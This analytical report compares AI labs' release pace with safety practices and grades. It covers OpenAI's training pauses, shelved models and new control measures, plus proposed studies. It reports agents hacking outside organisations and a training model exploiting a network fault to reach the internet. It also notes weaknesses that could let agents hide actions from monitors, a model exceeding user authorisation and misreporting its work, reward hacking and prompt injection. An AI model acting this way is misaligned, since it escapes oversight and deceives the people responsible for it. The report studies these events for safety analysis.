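French-Owen's essay gives little support to the shared-cause explanation in this case. He found that the automated checks on OpenAI's main codebase broke more often than one might expect, and that deploying the main program took hours. OpenAI built Codex quickly because a strong, senior team worked very hard and could borrow two experienced engineers overnight. Those strengths are different from the disciplined processes that people often infer from speed.

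### The evaluation windows compared

| Model and release date | Reported time | Whose time | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than six months | Staff and outside testers, including work on safeguards | Changed along the way |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | A week, or nine days | Staff testing for catastrophic risks | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About ten weeks before launch, and some weeks after | Outside red-teamers | Several early versions |
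| o3, April 2025 | Under a week for some | Some staff and outside testers | Some intermediate versions |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | More than 5,000 hours of red-teaming, over an unstated period | Staff and outside partners | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No comparable figure | Staff and outside testers | Not reported |

The two rows for GPT-4o show how much the reported testing time depends on who is counting. The model's system card says that outside red-teamers began in early March, so a reporter who had asked them could have written that OpenAI tested the model for ten weeks. The GPT-5 figure measures effort instead of calendar time, since 125 people working 40 hours each could do 5,000 hours of testing in one week.

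GPT-4's six months cover everything OpenAI did to make it safer, including further training, while the few days for o3 cover the time that some testers had near the end. People who say that testing fell from six months to a few days are therefore comparing different things. OpenAI announced o3 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access on 20 December 2024, almost four months before the release. But the model it released in April 2025 was a different version, so four months overstates how long that version was tested.

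The evaluation windows probably shrank, though by less than the headline suggests. OpenAI was also releasing more often. It published safety findings for six systems between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, four of them in January and February 2025. If its testing capacity grew more slowly than its number of launches, Little's law implies that each model got less time, even if nobody had decided to be careless.

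### Better tests or less time?

When OpenAI announced the revised framework in April 2025, it gave an innocent reason for testing more quickly. It said advances in reasoning had made it possible to improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". If a new model differs little from the last one, testers can focus on what has changed, and automated tests can cover the rest.

Automation would have to help a great deal to make up for the lost time. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. Suppose testers find a particular danger at a constant rate, after 60 days on average. They have a 95% chance of finding it within 180 days:

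1 − e^(−180/60) ≈ 0.95

In seven days, the chance is only 11%. To get it back to 95%, the lab would have to search about 26 times as fast, using more testers, automated attacks or both. That is quite possible for a danger that a computer can check for, such as whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. It's much harder if the delay came from a human expert slowly working out what to ask.

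The argument from small steps fits some models, but not GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap". Small updates can also go badly wrong, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in 2025.

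Schedule pressure is the best explanation for the original GPT-4o, because OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date before they had the test results. The evidence on o3 is less decisive. Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they may not be typical of OpenAI's testers, and Heidecke had a clear interest in defending the tests. Both sides may be partly right, since automation made a shorter test possible and competition gave OpenAI a reason to accept one.

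### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI first paused training on a large scale after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It began by stopping its frontier models from running on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

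The company also slowed down because it concluded on 7 August, after assessing Astra, that the model might have "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its framework. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

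OpenAI set several conditions for restarting. Staff had to isolate the computers that ran model-written code and design the network so that one break-in couldn't open a path to the internet. OpenAI also required stronger evidence that models behaved as intended throughout training. Before July, it had mainly monitored the runs it considered most dangerous and had missed some others that used tools. The new rules extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

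OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI set the conditions and decided when it had met them. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the company first thought it might be critically dangerous. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but didn't say by how long.

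### The September pause

The new defences failed on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. A research model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and got limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. The Russian news site The Insider also ties the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, so both incidents may have contributed.

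The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no official word that training had restarted. If outsiders can't tell whether a lab is training, they can hardly judge its caution from its launch dates.

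Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI fixed these and decided to train its frontier models without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't specify what improvements would justify restoring access.

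OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published less reassuring results from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

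OpenAI seems to have reacted faster the second time. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were behind it. If the September pause lasted 11 days, it began on the day of the escape. That is a real improvement in the company's ability to stop its systems. But the decision to restart in August looks premature, given how many weaknesses the agents found a few weeks later.

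### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what its users had authorised or accurately report what it had done.

This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because its tests changed a release decision before any customer was harmed. The company had strong reasons to go ahead. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that it was racing Anthropic to the stock market, and that both companies tentatively planned to go public as early as the end of the year. OpenAI's researchers had even started working on a famous mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved it.

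But the decision came only eight days after the September escape, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. With less scrutiny, OpenAI might have gone ahead with a launch despite the same test results. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre, in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, found it odd that people debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

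The failure also weakens the argument that small steps between models need less testing. At the start of September, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and particularly praised its respect for the limits of its authority. In a test where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra was, judging by its name, a modest update, yet it fell short on the same quality. A lab that assumed the good behaviour would carry over might have released it.

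Barez warned that a model can improve on the tests that revealed a problem while still having the underlying fault. OpenAI had built Astra's test from the Hugging Face attack, so the perfect score was encouraging but covered a kind of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew to look for.

### The new safety requirements

On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI proposed requiring labs to write a structured safety argument, called a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, takes the idea from aviation and nuclear power, but says AI is currently too unpredictable for the same rigour.

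Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.

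The veto may be the most important change, because the Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. Now one reviewer can block a run even if all the others want it. But the reviewers are senior employees of a company that wants the run to succeed, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

According to the Chinese technology site IThome, OpenAI said in November that it expects the new measures to slow its releases. It has also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the control room works in an emergency, it answers David Robinson's earlier complaint about a kill switch that failed.

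OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each is studying. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the deal falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. For instance, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

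### Does OpenAI stop only after an incident?

Both training pauses followed an escape, which supports the view that OpenAI acts only after something has gone wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra is one exception. An earlier one came in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed its first open model in years, which anyone would be able to download and modify. The Russian site Rambler quotes Altman as saying that the company couldn't take the model back once it was out. A vice-president added that the team needed more time to perfect it, so safety may not have been the only reason. But OpenAI used the delay at least partly for tests. Before releasing the model in August, it fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, the kind of test the Financial Times' sources had accused it of neglecting.

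OpenAI can therefore stop a release to prevent a harm that has not yet happened, at least when the danger is easy to see and a mistake would be permanent. Its record on internal work is worse. It was clear before the Hugging Face attack that agents with hacking skills need secure containment and full monitoring, but OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such training only after the attack.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the state of California accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and lists 80 incidents as signs of lost control. No court has yet tested these allegations. Many of the incidents may have come to light because OpenAI searched its own records after July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the length of the list may partly reflect how thoroughly OpenAI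 looked.

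## Release pace and safety ratings compared across labs

A single company's history can't show whether faster labs are generally less safe. Two groups of raters have each applied one method to several labs, so we can check whether the labs that release most often get the worst grades.

### What the raters graded

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public material and a voluntary questionnaire. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each of the 37 indicators should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

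| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
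| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The other three areas are current harms, safety frameworks and "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

The governance grade is the most relevant to critics of fast labs, but it rests on only four indicators, and the comments are more informative. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a launch without the agreement of top executives. At xAI, it found no procedure that links a breach of the company's danger thresholds to a decision about release. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but the institute also comments on its culture, saying the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways.

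The grades describe companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Of the eight companies in both this edition and the previous one, four got a lower grade, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had set up a durable replacement. A lab can therefore come first in the index while weakening its commitments, as Anthropic did after it dropped its promise to pause.

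In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded only the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already use.

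Governance had the widest gap between what companies promised and what at least one of them had shown to be feasible. The median score was 20%, while a company that combined the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

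The governance criteria include risk culture, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. But Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and they warn that documented commitments may not match what companies do. A company can earn points for culture by describing a good one, which is a weak test because, as INSAG expected, almost any organisation will claim to have a good culture.

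### Seven labs and a year of launches

To compare these grades with release pace, we define a release as a new general-purpose language model in a lab's main series. Models that a lab announced on the same day count as one release, and a model counts from its first public preview. Updates that keep the old name don't count, and neither do models made only for coding, images or sound. We also exclude o3-pro because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as the same underlying model as o3, given longer to think.

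The table applies this rule to launches in 2025, the last full calendar year before the index's evidence cutoff. It leaves out Alibaba and Mistral because they publish so many open models in so many sizes that any count of the major ones would be arbitrary. The index ranks are positions among the remaining seven labs, and *d* is the difference between a lab's two ranks. Labs with equal launch counts each get the average of the ranks they span.

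| Lab | New models in 2025 | Count | Release rank | Index rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3-mini; GPT-4.5; GPT-4.1; o3 with o4-mini; GPT-5; GPT-5.1; GPT-5.2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Opus 4 with Sonnet 4; Opus 4.1; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5; Opus 4.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Pro with 2.0 Flash-Lite; 2.5 Pro; 2.5 Flash; 2.5 Flash-Lite; 3 Pro; 3 Flash | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
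| xAI | Grok 3; Grok 4; Grok 4 Fast; Grok 4.1; Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | R1; V3.1; V3.2 | 3 | 5.5 | 7 | 2.25 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5; GLM-4.6; GLM-4.7 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* labs, the formula is

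ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The last column adds up to 19, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 19) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.66

The formula is slightly off when labs tie, and correcting for the two ties gives 0.65.

The correlation is positive, so labs that released more often tended to get better grades. Critics of fast labs would expect the opposite, and the result comes from an organisation with no obvious wish to flatter those labs. But seven labs is a very small sample, and the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. If pace and grades were unrelated, a correlation of 0.65 or stronger in either direction would still occur by chance more than one time in ten.

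### How easily the answer changes

Each row of the next table changes one choice and keeps the others as they were.

| Version | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| All seven labs | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Without Meta | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Each version number counted once | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Grades from the previous edition, December 2025 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Meta released only one model all year but ranked fourth on safety, which accounts for nearly half of the disagreement between the two rankings. Excluding Meta raises the correlation to 0.79, but the result still isn't statistically significant because the threshold is higher with six labs than with seven.

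Counting version numbers seems just as reasonable as counting models. Anthropic's three models numbered 4.5, released in separate months, would then count as one release. Google falls from joint second to sixth, because its six launches introduced only two new numbers. This change in counting method alone lowers the correlation to 0.37.

The last row passes the significance test. In the December 2025 edition, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth. By July, xAI had fallen to seventh of nine and Meta had risen to fourth. Someone using the earlier edition could truthfully report a significant correlation between fast releases and good safety grades, and could defend the choice because that edition came out at the end of the year in which the launches took place. But a researcher who tries four versions and reports the best one has more than a 5% chance of finding a significant correlation in pure noise.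 The chance would be about 19% if the four tests were independent, and it is somewhat lower here because they overlap heavily.

Choosing different months also changes the order. In the twelve months to 3 June 2026, Anthropic launched eight models by the same rule, seven of which appear in its *Release notes* from September 2025 onwards. OpenAI launched seven, or eight if its chat model GPT-5.5 Instant counts separately, and Google launched six. If OpenAI's count is seven, the order matches the index's ranking. But with three labs, two unrelated orderings match one time in six.

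Even a careful count of releases can miss some. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT have no launch entry for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, although they mention later updates or retirements for all three. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers does record GPT-5.5, on 24 April 2026. A count based only on the ChatGPT release notes would make OpenAI look considerably slower.

Counting features would change the comparison much more. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list changes on 11 separate days in August 2026, when the company launched no new model. Most were additions such as spending limits and new ways to manage files. A critic who counted them could call August one of Anthropic's busiest months, while a defender could point out that it had no model launch.

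Release pace and safety ratings were positively correlated in all four versions in the table, so this comparison doesn't support the claim that faster labs rate worse. It can't rule out a modest effect in that direction, and it is even weaker evidence about whether speed makes a lab safer.

### Why a fast lab might get good grades

Money is probably the main confounder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford to train several models a year and also to employ people who test them, write long frameworks and answer questionnaires. DeepSeek and Z.ai have much less money for either. If wealth raises release pace and grades separately, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Wealth isn't enough on its own, since Meta is one of the richest companies in the world but had one launch and received a D+.

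A lab's size and number of products can also affect both its release pace and its safety rating. A lab that sells a chatbot, a coding tool and a service for developers has more customers waiting for a new model and more reason to offer it in several sizes. It also has more outsiders looking for faults, which may have pushed it to set up bug bounties and reporting channels that graders can see.

The fourth confounder is disclosure, which is part of the rating itself. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and four more concern safety frameworks. If a lab publishes a system card with each launch, releasing six models a year gives the experts far more evidence to read than releasing one. Two labs could do identical testing and get different grades because only one published the results. These disclosure effects would produce a positive correlation between pace and grades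 even if speed somewhat harmed testing.

Researchers usually deal with confounders by estimating all the effects together. Here, they would have to estimate six numbers from only seven labs: a baseline and the effects of release pace, size, revenue, products and disclosure. With so few labs, the equation would fit almost perfectly whatever the true effects were.

Testing models directly avoids the problem of disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises results from a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched to compare how models behave as agents. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 did it 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The two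 labs at the top of the index therefore also did well on a test that gives no credit for paperwork, but Google, third in the index, did worse than xAI.

Google's newest models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Part of the contrast with the other test may come from comparing a cheaper Flash model with more powerful ones. Still, Google ranked near opposite ends on two sensible tests. Neither test measures culture, since a lab can train a well-behaved model and still ignore staff who report problems.

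Governments now influence launch dates too. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models over their hacking abilities. A gap between either company's releases in the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect government intervention more than the company's own choices.

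Most critics want to know whether a particular lab would be safer if it slowed down, but a comparison between labs doesn't measure that. People who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates, even though exercise raises their heart rates while they do it. In the same way, fast labs could rate better on safety than slow ones even if every lab got worse whenever it sped up.

### Missing and late safety documents

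xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The day before, the version of Grok that answers users on the social network X had posted praise of Hitler, for which xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but at first xAI published no results. It issued a model card, which is much the same thing as a system card, on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

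If Hendrycks was right, the tests were done, and Barak's charge of recklessness was partly about missing documents. The document still matters because, during those six weeks, nobody outside xAI could check whether the tests were any good or whether the results had affected the launch. The later finding that xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to its releases makes it harder to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

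Google also published its model card late, and its defence depends on what counts as a "release". According to Google's developer changelog, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experiment on 25 March 2025, opened a paid preview on 4 April, and issued the stable version on 17 June. The model card appeared on 16 April. Google said it had tested the model before the first launch and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

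By that standard, the card was two months early, but it was 22 days late for users of the experimental version and 12 days late for paying customers. The date when users get access is more relevant to safety, because a model can do the same damage whether or not its maker calls it an experiment. Google later opened a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and shut it down the following March, redirecting users to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro never had a stable version, so a policy of publishing documents only with the stable version would have left it without any.

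Google and xAI both published their safety documents late, Google by about three weeks and xAI by about six, although Google launched more models that year. Outsiders can easily measure the gap between a model's first public use and its safety document, and this gap is more closely related to oversight than the number of launches is. It doesn't show whether the tests were good, and xAI could have published on the first day without changing how it decided to release the model.

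### Holding back a model and pausing its training

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. His account needs more support than usual because an example of a company stopping by itself helped his argument. A test report describing the problem and how engineers fixed it would provide some. Without one, the delay looks to outsiders much like Meta's postponement of its largest Llama 4 model a year earlier, when engineers were reportedly struggling with its performance.

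Zuckerberg gave this account three months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, so it can't have helped Meta's grade. If graders accept it next time, they will credit Meta for a decision that nobody outside can check, but ignoring it will deny credit to a company that did the right thing.

Anthropic's problem with interpretation is the opposite one, because it continued to release models quickly in a year when it also stopped some of its riskiest work. Its release notes show these launches in the first nine months of 2026, before a further model in late September:

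| Date | Model | Days since the last launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 17 February | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 |

These gaps don't show how long Anthropic tested each model. Fable 5 came 12 days after Opus 4.8, but it belongs to the same class as Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since February. Anthropic said that without safeguards, Fable 5 could do serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity, so it had the weaker Opus 4.8 answer queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch because of a government directive, and restored it on 1 July. The suspension is therefore better evidence that Anthropic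 could withdraw a model quickly than that it would have chosen to.

Anthropic's halts in internal work were less visible. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for several weeks. It had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, so its halts, like OpenAI's, followed known failures.

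The day after that post, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1. A company can release a finished model while pausing training on its successors, so the timing isn't necessarily hypocritical. A training pause of a few weeks might not delay any launch. If it did, the delay would come months later, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary variation in the time between releases, which ranges from 12 to 73 days.

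## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Collecting more launch dates won't help outsiders to see decisions like these. They need observations on which the five explanations disagree.

### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | Pressure | Missing checks | Shared cause | Learning | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation window after a rival launches | Shrinks | Already short, hardly changes | Holds steady | May shrink, if the first release is small | Changes only if money or staffing does |
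| Releases close to announced dates | Worse than the lab's other releases | As bad as the others | As good as the others | No clear prediction | No different |
| Serious test findings | Seldom move a date | Rare, because the lab runs few tests | Often change a release, after a short delay | Mostly come after release and change the next model | Change releases equally often at fast and slow labs |
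| Incidents per release at similar capability | Higher after rushed launches | Higher at labs that omit tests | Lower at fast labs | Fall as a lab gains experience | The same at fast and slow labs |
| Extra safety staff | Finish more tests by the same date | Lengthen the process by adding tests | Shorten the process by sharing the work | Speed up repairs after release | Hardly affect pace |

The best way to distinguish competitive pressure from missing checks is to compare how long a lab tests its models around rival launches and at other times. A lab under pressure might normally test for six weeks but cut that to three when a competitor's launch threatens to take its customers. A lab that leaves out tests has little to cut, so its testing periods will be short even when no rival is about to launch.

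Hiring more testers helps distinguish missing checks from a shared cause. If ten new testers lengthen the release process, they are probably doing work that nobody did before. If the new testers shorten it, the lab was probably already doing the work but needed more people, as the FDA did before drug companies' fees paid for extra reviewers. Researchers should ignore the first few months because new testers need training.

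Incident counts are easy to misread because labs differ in how many of their incidents they notice. Suppose one lab has 20 incidents in a year and notices 90% of them, while another has 40 and notices a quarter. The first will report 18 and the second 10. Disclosure dates can also mislead. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to err on the side of disclosing incidents, so its count may rise even if its models behave no worse. Researchers should therefore record when each incident happened and who found it.

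### Evaluation windows after a rival's launch

Researchers could compare how long a lab gives its testers just after a rival's launch with how long it gives them at other times. System cards and outside testers' reports contain some of the dates, but not always for the same version of a model. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3. Researchers should therefore measure the testing period from the day testers receive the launch candidate.

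A simple before-and-after comparison would run out of quiet periods. Of the 31 models that the seven labs compared earlier launched in 2025, 24 came from OpenAI's rivals, or about one every 15 days. If those launches came at random, the chance of a 30-day period without one would be

e^(−30/15) ≈ 0.14

so only about one OpenAI launch in seven would follow a quiet month. The study would have to concentrate on unexpected launches by the closest competitors.

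An even better test would be to compare planned and actual release dates only for models already in testing when the rival launched. Outside evaluators may know the planned date because they have to schedule their own work. If a lab repeatedly cuts the remaining testing from four weeks to two after a rival's launch, but otherwise keeps to its plans, that is good evidence of pressure.

This study could overstate the effect of pressure. A lab that wants to answer a rival quickly may choose a minor model that never needed much testing, so its window will look short even though the lab didn't rush the tests. The data would also omit what may be the lab's best decisions, those to cancel a model after a bad test, because a cancelled model has no release date.

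Evaluation windows before public release also miss the dangers of internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. A good study would therefore also record how much testing was done before staff began using the model widely, but labs rarely publish when that use began.

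### Releases near announced dates

A second study could copy the research on drug-review deadlines. Researchers would list the dates labs had announced in advance, such as those of developer conferences and promised launches, and compare models released near those dates with the same lab's other models. They would count safety problems in the 90 days after each release, including withdrawals and emergency changes to safeguards. The people classifying the problems shouldn't know which models were released near those dates.

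This comparison could be wrong in either direction. A lab may announce a date only when it is confident that the model is nearly ready, which would make deadlines look harmless. But a heavily promoted model attracts more users and journalists, who will find more of its faults, and that would make deadlines look worse than they are.

Sample size is a bigger difficulty. Suppose 20% of ordinary releases need a safety correction and 40% of releases near an announced date do. Researchers would need about 82 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this doubling at the 5% significance level. At 31 releases a year, that would take more than five years, even if half of them fell near an announced date.

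Researchers could learn faster from events that are more common than actual harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), proposes that labs report near misses, test results, and cases where internal procedures failed or staff didn't adopt them. If labs also reported how many planned tests were unfinished at launch, researchers could look for the effect of a deadline before anyone was harmed. Kolt and colleagues think mandatory reporting of test results could discourage labs from speeding up at the expense of safety. That would be good for the public, but it would make the effect of speed on safety harder to study.

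A change in federal law could give researchers better deadlines to study. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release under this proposal, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Labs could then release models that CAISI hadn't finished evaluating, but researchers could usefully compare those models with the ones it had.

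### Asking the staff

Outsiders could also survey a lab's employees, anonymously and repeatedly, about what happens when safety and speed conflict. Such surveys measure what psychologists call "safety climate", which is how much priority staff currently think their organisation gives to safety. Safety climate is easier to measure than the unspoken assumptions that are part of culture.

The psychologist Dov Zohar developed the first well-known safety-climate questionnaire in 1980. In a later study of 53 work groups at one factory, he found that groups with better scores had fewer minor injuries over the following five months. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many such studies and found that climate predicted injuries, but injuries predicted climate somewhat better. Part of the correlation therefore reflects workers rating their employer lower after an accident. The best single predictor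 of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety.

Research on nuclear power is more relevant to AI labs than these injury studies. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues analysed a survey of nearly all American nuclear plants. Plants that scored higher on safety culture tended to do better on several measures of plant safety at the time, but the evidence about later performance was weaker.

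A survey also gave a warning at BP's Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion. In late 2004, the consulting firm Telos questioned more than 1,000 people there and found an exceptional level of fear of a catastrophe. BP had the results in January 2005, two months before the explosion. The survey revealed a danger that the injury rate had not, but BP didn't make the refinery safe in time.

An outside body could ask staff at AI labs the same questions every six months. Besides opinions, it should ask about events, such as whether they had seen a test result change a release or had kept a concern to themselves because of a launch date. If launch pressure is the problem, scores should fall before launches and recover afterwards. If the lab leaves out checks, many employees may be unable to name anyone who can stop a release, no matter when they are asked.

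In small teams, survey answers are harder to keep anonymous and the results are less precise. With 20 answers split roughly evenly between yes and no, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so researchers would notice only large changes. Employees also have a reason to answer favorably, because a bad score could lower the value of their shares, especially if the company is about to go public. The most worried employees may already have resigned, so the survey should include anyone who left in the past year.

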